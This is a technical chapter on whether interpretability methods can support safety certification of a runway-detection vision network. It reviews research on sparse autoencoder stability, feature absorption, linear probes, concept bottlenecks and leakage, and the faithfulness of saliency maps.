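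In the three-atom example, $\mu$ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so one active atom is safe but two are not, as we saw with (5, 4).

For lists of 384 numbers and 4,096 atoms, $\mu$ cannot fall below about 0.049, so even an ideal dictionary has a guarantee only up to ten active atoms. But Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD produced a cluster of atoms that each pointed in almost the same direction as another atom, and at that coherence the guarantee covers one active atom at most. A developer can't cite the theorem as evidence for such a dictionary. The answer may still be unambiguous, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary and depends on the single worst pair of atoms.

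Learning $D$ as well is even harder. Under standard assumptions about the noise, the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the number of atoms, so learning a dictionary four times as large takes at least sixteen times as much data.

### Running the analysis twice

If the activations determined the atoms, two training runs on the same activations should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed that set the starting weights differed. They paired the atoms of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings matched it to the same atom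 and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the atoms were shared. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times the size, 30 per cent were. The criterion isn't strict, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the atoms in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

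Later work clarifies what the unstable atoms are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an atom reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the dictionaries were half the size and Gerasimov's team compared only decoders. Most atoms reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

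When Gerasimov and colleagues removed the stable atoms, reconstruction and the model's predictions got clearly worse, while removing four times as many unstable atoms had little effect. The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. They also lay in a region of activation space that was much the same from run to run, so different SAEs seemed to be dividing the same region differently.

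This is reassuring for someone who wants to know roughly what a language model represents, but less so for certification, because the measured effect is an average. Unstable atoms were active at 0.18 per cent of positions in the text, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. An atom that represents low sun through haze would also barely affect the runway network's average error, but it might be the one an investigator needs.

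How many atoms recur across seeds also depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on the smallest Pythia model. With 64 active atoms per input, 64 per cent of the atoms turned up in all three runs. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256, although at 256 nearly four fifths of the atoms were hardly ever active. The matches look genuine, because paired atoms were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings.

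Lim and colleagues also found that a developer may not need many runs to tell which atoms will recur. Given one stable and one unstable atom, a simple classifier using six statistics from a single run could pick the stable one 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close an atom's ten nearest neighbours were to it. Crowded atoms were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This fits poorly with the theory of recovery, which favours atoms that are far apart.

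### Making dictionaries stable

Fel and colleagues changed the method itself to restrict where atoms can point. An atom in an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, including ones that no real activation takes. An archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too slow, so they first reduced the activations to 32,000 cluster centres and let each atom deviate slightly from the averages.

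They tried this on DINOv2, the family of vision networks from which the runway network comes. Their stability score is the average similarity between the atoms of two dictionaries, once the atoms have been matched as well as possible. It rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while the dictionary still explained about 89 per cent of the variance. This is the strongest result on stability so far.

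Some of this agreement may come from the starting point. The published code initializes each atom at one of the cluster centres, so if the runs share their centres, they also begin from the same dictionary. A developer could get perfect agreement from any SAE by never changing the seed, but that wouldn't show that the SAE had found the right atoms. The atoms also became more alike, with coherence rising from 0.73 to 0.97, which makes the coefficients harder to determine.

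A test with known answers helps with the first worry. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, ran them through vision networks and checked whether the dictionary had a separate atom for each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE classified objects as present or absent with 95 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for TopK. The TopK result is weak, because in a set of 20 objects, 16 are missing from any collage, so an atom that was never active would be right 80 per cent of the time. The archetypal method seems to find real structure that TopK mostly misses, at least where the objects are few and the dictionary has exactly the right size.

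All these experiments repeat the analysis on the same network. If a developer retrains the runway network for a new airport, however, training may rotate a layer's axes without affecting the output. The old and new atoms could then mean the same things but point in unrelated directions. The developer would have to compare them by when they are active on the same images, as Lim and colleagues did for paired atoms.

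### Atoms at different levels of detail

A developer also has to choose how many atoms to learn, and this choice changes what the atoms mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some number of atoms gives a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, and moved atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see whether reconstruction improved.

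Some atoms in the larger dictionary added new information. The SAE with 1,536 atoms had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. In all, 657 of its atoms had no close match in the smaller SAE. Others only split or combined what the smaller dictionary already contained. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms cover everything, and a blue square uses two of them. A dictionary with nine atoms can give each combination its own atom, so a blue square uses only one. The loss rewards this, even though the network has only six features.

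To see how often atoms can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. It broke an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. A language model shown only the descriptions of the parts picked the right atom out of five in 73 per cent of cases. The parts accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms, so the breakdown misses something in many atoms.

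Engineers can work with several levels of detail, since requirements also come in levels, each refining the one above. But dictionary levels don't nest in this way, because an atom in a large dictionary often blends several atoms from a smaller one. An atom for "wet threshold at dusk" would have to trace to separate requirements on thresholds, wet surfaces and light.

Sparsity does more damage when one feature always comes with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by direction $p$ and "the word is 'short'" by direction $c$, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that its activations for "short" are $p + c$. A faithful dictionary uses both atoms with coefficient 1, and the penalty is proportional to 2. If the second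 atom instead points along $p + c$, it can reconstruct the activations by itself with coefficient 1.41, and the atom for S has coefficient 0. Reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favors this second dictionary, even though its atom for S fails to activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues first confirmed this in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One atom seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), but it did not activate on "short". Another atom, which responded to variants of "short", carried the missing information. When the researchers removed that atom,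 the model lost much of its ability to name the first letter. Removing everything in the atom except its "starts with S" part had almost no effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Similarly, a landing network might have an atom for threshold bars that works at every airport but one, because images from that airport activate a separate atom that also encodes the threshold. A reviewer could look at hundreds of images on which the threshold atom is active and find nothing wrong, because the fault shows only in images where the atom should be active and isn't.

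### What the atoms leave out

Whatever $Dx$ fails to reproduce is still in the network and affects its output. Leask and colleagues report the size of this residue for their GPT-2 dictionaries, along with a measure called loss recovered, which they compute by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. A score of 100 per cent means that the model's predictions are as good as before, and 0 means that they are as bad as if the whole layer were set to zero.

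| Atoms | Average squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Adding atoms reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 atoms, cut the error by 18 per cent, and the last cut it by 6 per cent.

A score of 98 per cent can still leave too much error, because it is measured against a model with an erased layer, which is useless. Suppose the runway network has an average corner error of one pixel, and erasing a layer raises it to 101. A dictionary that recovers 98 per cent of that difference leaves an error of three pixels, which is over the limit. In vision networks, dictionaries also leave more of the activations unexplained. With 32 active atoms on DINOv2, K-SVD explained 82 per cent of the variance and an SAE 79 per cent.

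Researchers often avoid reconstruction error by adding back the residue, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, before they run the rest of the model, as Chanin and colleagues did. That is sensible in an experiment on individual atoms, but in a certification file it would leave part of the model's computation unexamined.

### Readable atoms in random networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well they can describe its atoms. A language model reads examples that activate an atom and writes a description. A second run then predicts from the description which words activate the atom, and the score measures how well it does.

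In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score can tell trained models from random ones. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. These models could not do anything useful, yet in many settings their atoms scored about as well as those of the trained models. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and the scores dropped close to chance.

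This is probably because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If the word "runway" always enters as the same vector, it leaves a trace that an SAE can find even after random multiplications. The atoms of random models did mostly respond to one or a few words, while those of trained models grew more abstract in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which trained networks yielded much more meaningful atoms. So SAEs can pick up what a network has learned, but a good description of an atom doesn't prove that the network learned it, since an atom that responds to haze may only show that the image contained haze.

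Showing that the network uses an atom requires intervening on it, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", or connecting it to the output in some other way. Fel and colleagues compared atoms with the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the closest atoms in a vision transformer with the largest dictionary averaged 0.29 for a TopK SAE and still only 0.50 for the archetypal SAE.

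### Components or descriptions

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to pick whatever size suits the task. A developer could likewise argue that the decomposition doesn't need to be unique, because source code isn't unique either. Two programmers given the same requirements will write different programs, and an authority can approve both. A developer could also freeze one dictionary and keep it under configuration control like any other file, so it would hardly matter what another seed might have produced.

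The comparison fails because the aircraft runs the programmer's code, whereas a dictionary only describes a network that runs without it. The network runs the same way even if the description is incomplete. A developer could address this by building the dictionary into the network, so that later layers receive $Dx$ instead of $z$. The atoms would then be components of the network, and the residue would be discarded. This would reduce accuracy by a measurable amount, and the developer would still have to show that each atom represents the feature it is named for, which is difficult because of absorption.

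Current dictionaries meet none of the four conditions in full. Stability has improved most. Archetypal SAEs come close to meeting this condition for repeated analysis of a fixed vision network, and Gerasimov and colleagues built reproducible dictionaries for GPT-2 by pooling the stable atoms of several runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Researchers can establish an atom's tie to behaviour by experiment, one atom at a time. Dictionaries remain incomplete by a margin that would matter for a two-pixel tolerance. Identifiability is not guaranteed at realistic sizes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the method's problems.

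An atom can still give an engineer a useful lead on something in the network that nobody thought to look for, such as a response to compression artefacts in the sky. For a property the engineer can already name, training a simple classifier on labelled examples is more direct. Chanin and colleagues also trained such classifiers on the same activations, using words labelled with their first letter, and no SAE atom detected first letters as well as the classifiers did.

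## Human-defined concepts: writing requirements for a hidden layer

With classifiers like those Chanin and colleagues trained for first letters, an engineer first defines a concept and then checks whether a layer represents it, whereas in dictionary learning the engineer names features after they are learned. Defining the concept first suits certification because the concept can come from a requirement, which links the two before anyone examines the network.

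### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. To probe the runway network for "threshold marking visible", an engineer might collect 200 images in which the painted bars are visible and 200 in which snow, wear or distance hides them. The engineer runs all 400 through the network and averages a layer's activations over the patches, which gives one list $h$ of 384 numbers per image. Fitting the probe then means finding weights $v$ and an offset $c$ such that

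$$v \cdot h + c > 0$$

for images with a visible marking, and not for the others. The probe's accuracy on new images shows how well the layer encodes the concept in this simple form. If the marking is hidden mainly in distant images, however, the probe may learn distance instead, so the two sets should match in distance and light.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, scale $v$ to length 1 and call it a concept activation vector. It points from the images without the concept towards those with it. The method needs few examples, and some of their experiments used 30 pictures from a search engine. But the vector also picks up incidental features of the pictures. When Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort images of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. An engineer who photographed threshold markings mostly at large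 airports might get a vector that represents large airports instead of the markings.

### Present in a layer or used by it

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains some information, but later layers may ignore it. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input's structure, as Heap and colleagues found with dictionary atoms. Kim and colleagues therefore also measure how the output responds when the activations move along the concept vector. If $F$ is the part of the network after the layer, the sensitivity for an image with activations $h$ is

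$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v) - F(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla F(h) \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for "threshold marking visible" is (0.6, 0.8), and the probe makes no mistakes. If the gradient of a corner's horizontal position is (4, −3) pixels per unit of activation, the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The layer encodes the marking perfectly, yet a small change along the vector doesn't move the corner. With a gradient of (4, 3), the sensitivity would be 4.8. Moving the activations half a unit along the vector would then shift the corner by about 2.4 pixels, which is more than the tolerance.

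For classifiers, Kim and colleagues summarise the result as the share of images in a class whose sensitivity is positive. They used these scores to confirm some obvious links, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Because the score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, a concept that always matters a little scores as high as one that always matters a lot. For the runway network, the sign means very little, since a visible marking should make the predicted corner more accurate rather than shift it to the left. An engineer would look at the size of the sensitivity instead.

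Even a random set of images yields a vector. To exclude meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random counterexamples and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test doesn't show whether the vector represents the named concept or something that usually accompanies it.

With these tools, an engineer can write two kinds of requirement for a hidden layer. The first specifies what the layer must encode, for example "a probe shall detect a visible threshold marking in 99 per cent of images at every distance in the operational design domain." The second limits what the output may depend on, for example by requiring that compression artefacts in the sky not move a corner by more than a tenth of a pixel. The second kind comes closer to the purpose of traceability because it addresses unintended functions, but it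 only works for those that somebody has thought of. A slope measured at one point may also miss the effect of a larger change.

### Rules that connect concepts to outputs

A requirement can also state how a concept inside the network should relate to its output. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tried this on pedestrian detection, a central safety problem for automated driving. The rule was that heads and limbs belong to a person. If a detector's hidden layer registers an arm somewhere in the image but the detector reports no person there, it has probably missed a pedestrian.

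They took two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, and left their weights unchanged. To one layer at a time they attached small probes that mark where in the image an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle appears. They then evaluated the rule at every pixel. The probes and detectors give degrees of confidence, so Schwalbe and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If $a$ is the confidence in a body part and $b$ the confidence in a person, one version gives the rule "body part implies person" the truth value

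$$1 - a + ab$$

With confidences of 0.9 for an arm and 0.1 for a person, the value is 0.19, which is low enough for an alarm. With 0.6 and 0.45, it is 0.67. Rounding the second pair to yes or no would turn a doubtful case into a clear breach. The fuzzy versions performed slightly better in the experiments.

The rule compares the network with itself, so it needs no correct answers and can run while the car is driving. For EfficientDet, one setting caught at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were justified. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because an alarm on every image would catch all the faults, and the share of justified alarms would equal the share of faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues give this share as 27.7 per cent, which fits their scores for Mask R-CNN, but the scores for EfficientDet imply about 58 per cent. A stricter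 setting is better evidence that the rule works, because it caught a tenth of the faulty images and at least 95 per cent of its alarms were justified.

None of this is a guarantee, and Schwalbe and colleagues don't claim it is. They point out that a breach of the rule isn't always an error, and that rules about anatomy can carry human bias and lead to unfair safety guarantees. The probes were also rough. Their overlap with the labelled areas for wrists, scored as in Bau and colleagues' study, was at most 0.18. An implication is also true whenever its first part is false, so the monitor raises no alarm if the layer doesn't register the limb. The images the monitor scored lowest were still useful to developers, showing, for example, that EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden.

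A similar rule for the runway network would require the threshold bars to lie inside the four reported corners. If a probe located the bars 40 pixels to the left of the reported runway, the system could raise an alarm in flight without knowing the runway's true position.

### Properties found in the units themselves

Schwalbe's team wrote its rule in advance, but an engineer can also search a layer for statements that turn out to be true. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a layer by which of its rectifier units are on and which are off. In one of their examples, a network has two inputs, and its first two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. Whenever the first unit is on and the second is off, the network chooses class 1. In general, such a layer property has the form

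$$\sigma(x) \Rightarrow P(F(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $\sigma$ is a pattern of units that are on or off, $F$ is the whole network and $P$ is a statement about its output.

To find such patterns, they run many inputs through the network, record the units' states and train a decision tree to predict the output from those states. A path through the tree is a candidate if every recorded input that follows it gets the same output. A solver then tries to prove that each candidate holds for every possible input.

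Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the FAA was developing. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units. From the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, it recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs. After tightening this pattern twice, they proved that it always leads to "clear of conflict". They then used the tightened pattern to prove in two steps that certain distant encounters always receive this answer. Proving that these encounters produce the pattern took two minutes and proving that the pattern produces the answer took five, compared with 31 minutes for the direct proof.

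Like a low-level requirement, this pattern follows from the conditions on the input and is sufficient for the correct output. However, the proof required fixing 48 of the layer's 50 units. Although the guarantee covers every input, no reviewer could judge whether those 48 states are the right ones. The method also produced statements in physical terms, such as that the speeds of the two aircraft make no difference at one particular distance and pair of angles. Specialists were able to confirm that this was valid and new because ACAS Xu, unlike an image network, takes a few readable quantities as input.

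For image networks, Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues reversed the implication. In their feature-guided analysis, people label images with features such as "shadow present", and a decision tree learns which unit values go with each feature. A rule might be that the feature is present if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34. The table gives some results for TaxiNet, the network that helps aircraft taxi, as reprinted by Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. Precision is the share of images matching the rule that have the feature. Recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule.

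| Feature | Conditions in rule | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line: present | 4 | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Position: right | 3 | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Shadow: present | 3 | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Heading: towards | 7 | 73.9% | 16.5% |
| Position: on | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Skid: no | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 3.5 | 76.7% | 61.9% |

The rules for the centre line are short enough for a certification file. But every rule in the table had 100 per cent precision on the training images, including the one that was always wrong on the test images. With only 450 labelled images, a decision tree can easily find a pattern that fits by chance. On YOLOv4-Tiny, a detector for road scenes, average precision was similar, at 74 per cent, but recall was only 32 per cent and the rules had 18 conditions on average.

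Formica and colleagues couldn't repeat these experiments because Boeing owns the TaxiNet data and the original code isn't public. They rewrote the method and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits and images of lymphoma. Average precision rose above 99 per cent on both. But their features were much easier to find, because each was one of the network's answers or a group of them, such as 1, 4 and 7 for "line". The rule for the digit 2 begins with a unit just before the output, and that unit appears to be the network's score for 2. High precision in these cases doesn't show that the method would find a shadow or a worn marking, which the network wasn't trained to report.

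A rule can be useful even if its conditions have no human name. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses rules about unit values in TaxiNet to guard against wrong answers. One rule matched 755 of 5,554 images, and the network had failed on all 755. The rule was derived from these same images, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

### Specifications in everyday words

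These methods need labelled images for every concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors of 512 numbers, and the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To get a direction for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the vectors for sentences such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fit a linear map from a layer of the network under examination to CLIP's space. They measure a concept's strength in an image by the cosine of the angle between the mapped activations and the concept's direction.

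Developers can then write specifications that compare strengths, for example

$$\mathrm{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

This requires that whenever the network outputs "truck", its activations point more towards wheels than towards ears. Mangal and colleagues tested such statements on ResNet18, an image classifier with 96.7 per cent accuracy on a dataset of ten classes. They derived 522 comparisons from the attributes people had labelled in the images. On test images of trucks, all the comparisons except those involving text held at consistently high rates. Results for the other classes were similar.

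To go beyond test images, Mangal and colleagues used a solver to check all activations within a box. For each of the layer's 512 numbers, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value that any image of the class produced. The solver took only seconds because the hidden layer feeds directly into a single linear output layer. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Every specification held in three of the smaller boxes, but each of those boxes contained just one image.

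They often blame the failures on noise in the boxes. If one image gives two units the values (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), a box that covers both also contains (1, 1), which perhaps no photograph produces. With 512 units there are far more of these combinations. This explains the failures but doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to describe mathematically which activations real images can produce.

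If the truck specification held over a large region, it would give some evidence of what the network uses. If the output layer ignored wheels, the solver could reduce their strength without changing the answer and find a counterexample. In a box around a single image, the same specification shows only that wheels were more prominent than ears in that image's activations, which an ordinary test would also show.

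Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to the way they measure concepts. Their translation captured 79 per cent of the variance in CLIP's activations. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified an aeroplane as a ship. CLIP classified it correctly, but ResNet18's translated activations were also classified as a ship. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence of an imperfect translation, but an engineer might welcome it, because the translation preserved ResNet18's mistake. CLIP's vocabulary is a bigger concern for the runway network. Mangal and colleagues would not attempt a proof for a concept that CLIP represents poorly, and CLIP may represent "threshold marking" poorly because the phrase is much rarer than "wheels".

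### Concept bottlenecks

Developers who can still choose the architecture don't have to search a layer for concepts. They can build a layer whose units are the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two, so that the answer is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The first part of the model, $g$, turns an image into values for named concepts, and the second part, $f$, receives only those values. In one application by Koh and colleagues, $g$ identifies signs such as bone spurs on an X-ray, and $f$ uses them to rate the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct its value and see how the rating changes. Koh and colleagues found that such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

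A bottleneck for the runway network could report the lines of the runway's two sides and two ends. Yes-or-no concepts such as "threshold marking visible" wouldn't work, since nobody can calculate a corner's position from them. Each corner is the point where two of the lines cross, so a few statements of conventional code could replace $f$, each with its own low-level requirement. The hard part would then be $g$, which would have to find the lines as precisely as the old network had to find the corners.

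Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to getting the concepts right.

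### Leakage through the concepts

A concept value can carry information beyond its concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the value for "threshold marking visible" is 0.91 in clear air and 0.99 in haze. Both values correctly indicate that the marking is visible. But if $f$ multiplies this value by 50 pixels, haze moves the predicted corner by four pixels, even though haze isn't on the list of concepts. Joint training encourages leakage because passing extra information through the concept values can lower the loss on the answer. A reviewer who relied on the concept labels would attribute the shift to the marking.

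*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept values carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious countermeasures don't fully remove it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) traced concept predictions back to the images and found that the parts of an image behind a prediction didn't correspond to anything meaningful, so a value labelled "wing colour" may not come from the wing. The paper questions joint training in particular. Its evidence depends on methods that trace outputs to pixels, and these are open to doubt, since Kim and colleagues cite work in which the maps they produce looked similar for trained and random networks.

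Rounding each value to yes or no would close the channel in the haze example, but it would not work for the runway lines, where the network is supposed to report decimals. An ordinary bottleneck requires only that the concept be predictable from the value. A 2025 proposal, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds a training condition that the value also be predictable from the concept. A value that alternates between 0.91 and 0.99 while the marking stays visible breaks this condition, so training would discourage it.

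Other researchers replace $f$ with rules that an engineer can check. The model in Debot, Barbiero and colleagues' *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) learns a set of logical rules over concepts, and a neural component selects one of them for each image. Because all the rules are visible, standard tools can prove before deployment that none of them gives a forbidden answer. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) gives an example of such a constraint, that a model predicting black wings must predict neither white wings nor a pigeon. The proof covers only the step from concepts to answer. A neural network still predicts whether the bird has black wings, and could be wrong. The rule is also selected by a neural network, and the choice could depend on something that no concept describes.

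The earliest bottlenecks also needed a label for every concept in every training image. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models such as CLIP have removed this need, and many newer bottlenecks take their concepts from CLIP. These take less work to build, but a certification authority would also have to trust CLIP's representation of each concept. In *CHOQOLATE* itself, the hierarchy that organises the concepts is also learned during training, so part of the structure is again unspecified.

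### Whether to explain a network or avoid it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black-box models and use models that people can understand directly. She reasoned that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because one that was right for all of them would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Rudin also disputed that understandable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of previous arrests. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand.

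The usual reply is that cameras don't deliver meaningful quantities. Delseny and colleagues describe linear models as easy to interpret and amenable to mathematical proof, but poor at problems that are complex or have many inputs. They consider neural networks effective for those problems. A linear model of the runway image would assign a fixed weight to each of 150,528 pixel values, and if the runway appeared ten pixels further left, its pixel values would be multiplied by different weights. Kim and colleagues also object that replacing a network that already works well can be costly.

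For images, Rudin pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of known examples, so a person can see which comparisons led to the answer. But convolutional layers still compute the similarity, and nobody specified what those layers respond to. Concept bottlenecks have the same limit, because unreadable layers do most of the perceptual processing before the readable stage begins. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues show that readable hidden layers are possible, though so far only in small language models that run very slowly.

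Her point about explanations applies less strongly to probes. A probe is used to make a limited claim, such as that a layer encodes whether the threshold marking is visible, rather than to reproduce the whole network, and a developer can measure how often the claim is wrong. Her advice is easy to follow for parts of a landing aid that work with readable quantities, such as the calculation of distance from the corners, and engineers already write those parts by hand.

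### Who validates the list of concepts

Mangal and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the concepts. For a landing aid, these experts would probably be pilots and the specialists who design runway markings. They can say what a runway looks like and which markings a pilot uses, but they can't know which cues a network needs. The network might locate the runway's corners by the change in texture between asphalt and grass, which may be a good cue even if no pilot would think to list it.

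A developer could test whether the list is complete by predicting the corners from the listed concepts alone. If the network's average error is 0.8 pixels and the best prediction from the concepts is off by three pixels, the network must be using something that isn't on the list. The test doesn't identify what is missing, but dictionary learning could suggest candidates for an expert to name.

Leakage makes this test unreliable. Koh and colleagues found that bottlenecks perform about as well as ordinary networks, which could mean that their concepts were complete or that the concept values carried the missing information. Even without leakage, the test covers only the images in the dataset. If a compression artefact appears in every image from one source, always in the same place relative to the runway, the listed concepts may predict the corners just as well as the artefact does. The gap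 would then be close to zero even if the network relied on the artefact alone.

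## Faithfulness: when an explanation counts as evidence

A list of concepts can predict the runway corners accurately and still misdescribe how the network finds them. Other kinds of explanation can fail in the same way. An assessor therefore has to ask how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what the network computes.

Suppose the runway network locates a corner of the runway using a compression artefact in the sky, and the developer submits a picture that highlights the threshold bars. The picture is plausible, because a pilot would look at the bars too, but it is unfaithful because the network did not use them. If the network used both cues, a picture of the artefact alone would be faithful but incomplete. A printout of every weight would be faithful and complete, but a pilot could not use it on final approach. A few words on a display may serve a pilot better,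 even though they leave out nearly everything. An assessor needs faithfulness first, since an unfaithful explanation misdescribes the network being assessed.

An unfaithful explanation can look right, so you can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Ward and Habli (2020) warn in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* that explanations in safety-critical systems must reliably describe how the model works, no matter how satisfying readers find them.

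### Maps of influential pixels

In the simplest kind of saliency map, each pixel's score is the gradient, or how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) reasoned that a map reflecting what a network has learned should change when the learning is undone. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

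Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and pixel value, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were already scrambled. For the product, the outline comes from the pixel values. Suppose a painted bar has brightness 0.9, the asphalt beside it has brightness 0.1, and a random network gives gradients of about +1 or −1 everywhere. The products are then about ±0.9 on the bar and ±0.1 on the asphalt, so the bar stands out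 even though the network can't detect a runway.

Passing these tests proves little, since a map of random noise that varied with the weights would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes or fails also depends on the images used. In its modified tests, each image contains several objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passes by highlighting that object. A developer therefore can't just cite published results for a method, and would have to repeat the test on the runway network with runway images.

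Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network, but not what a reader can infer from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on such inferences. It applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, another popular method. Both compare the image with a baseline, such as an all-black picture, and both are "complete" in a narrow technical sense, which is that the scores add up to the difference in output:

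$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

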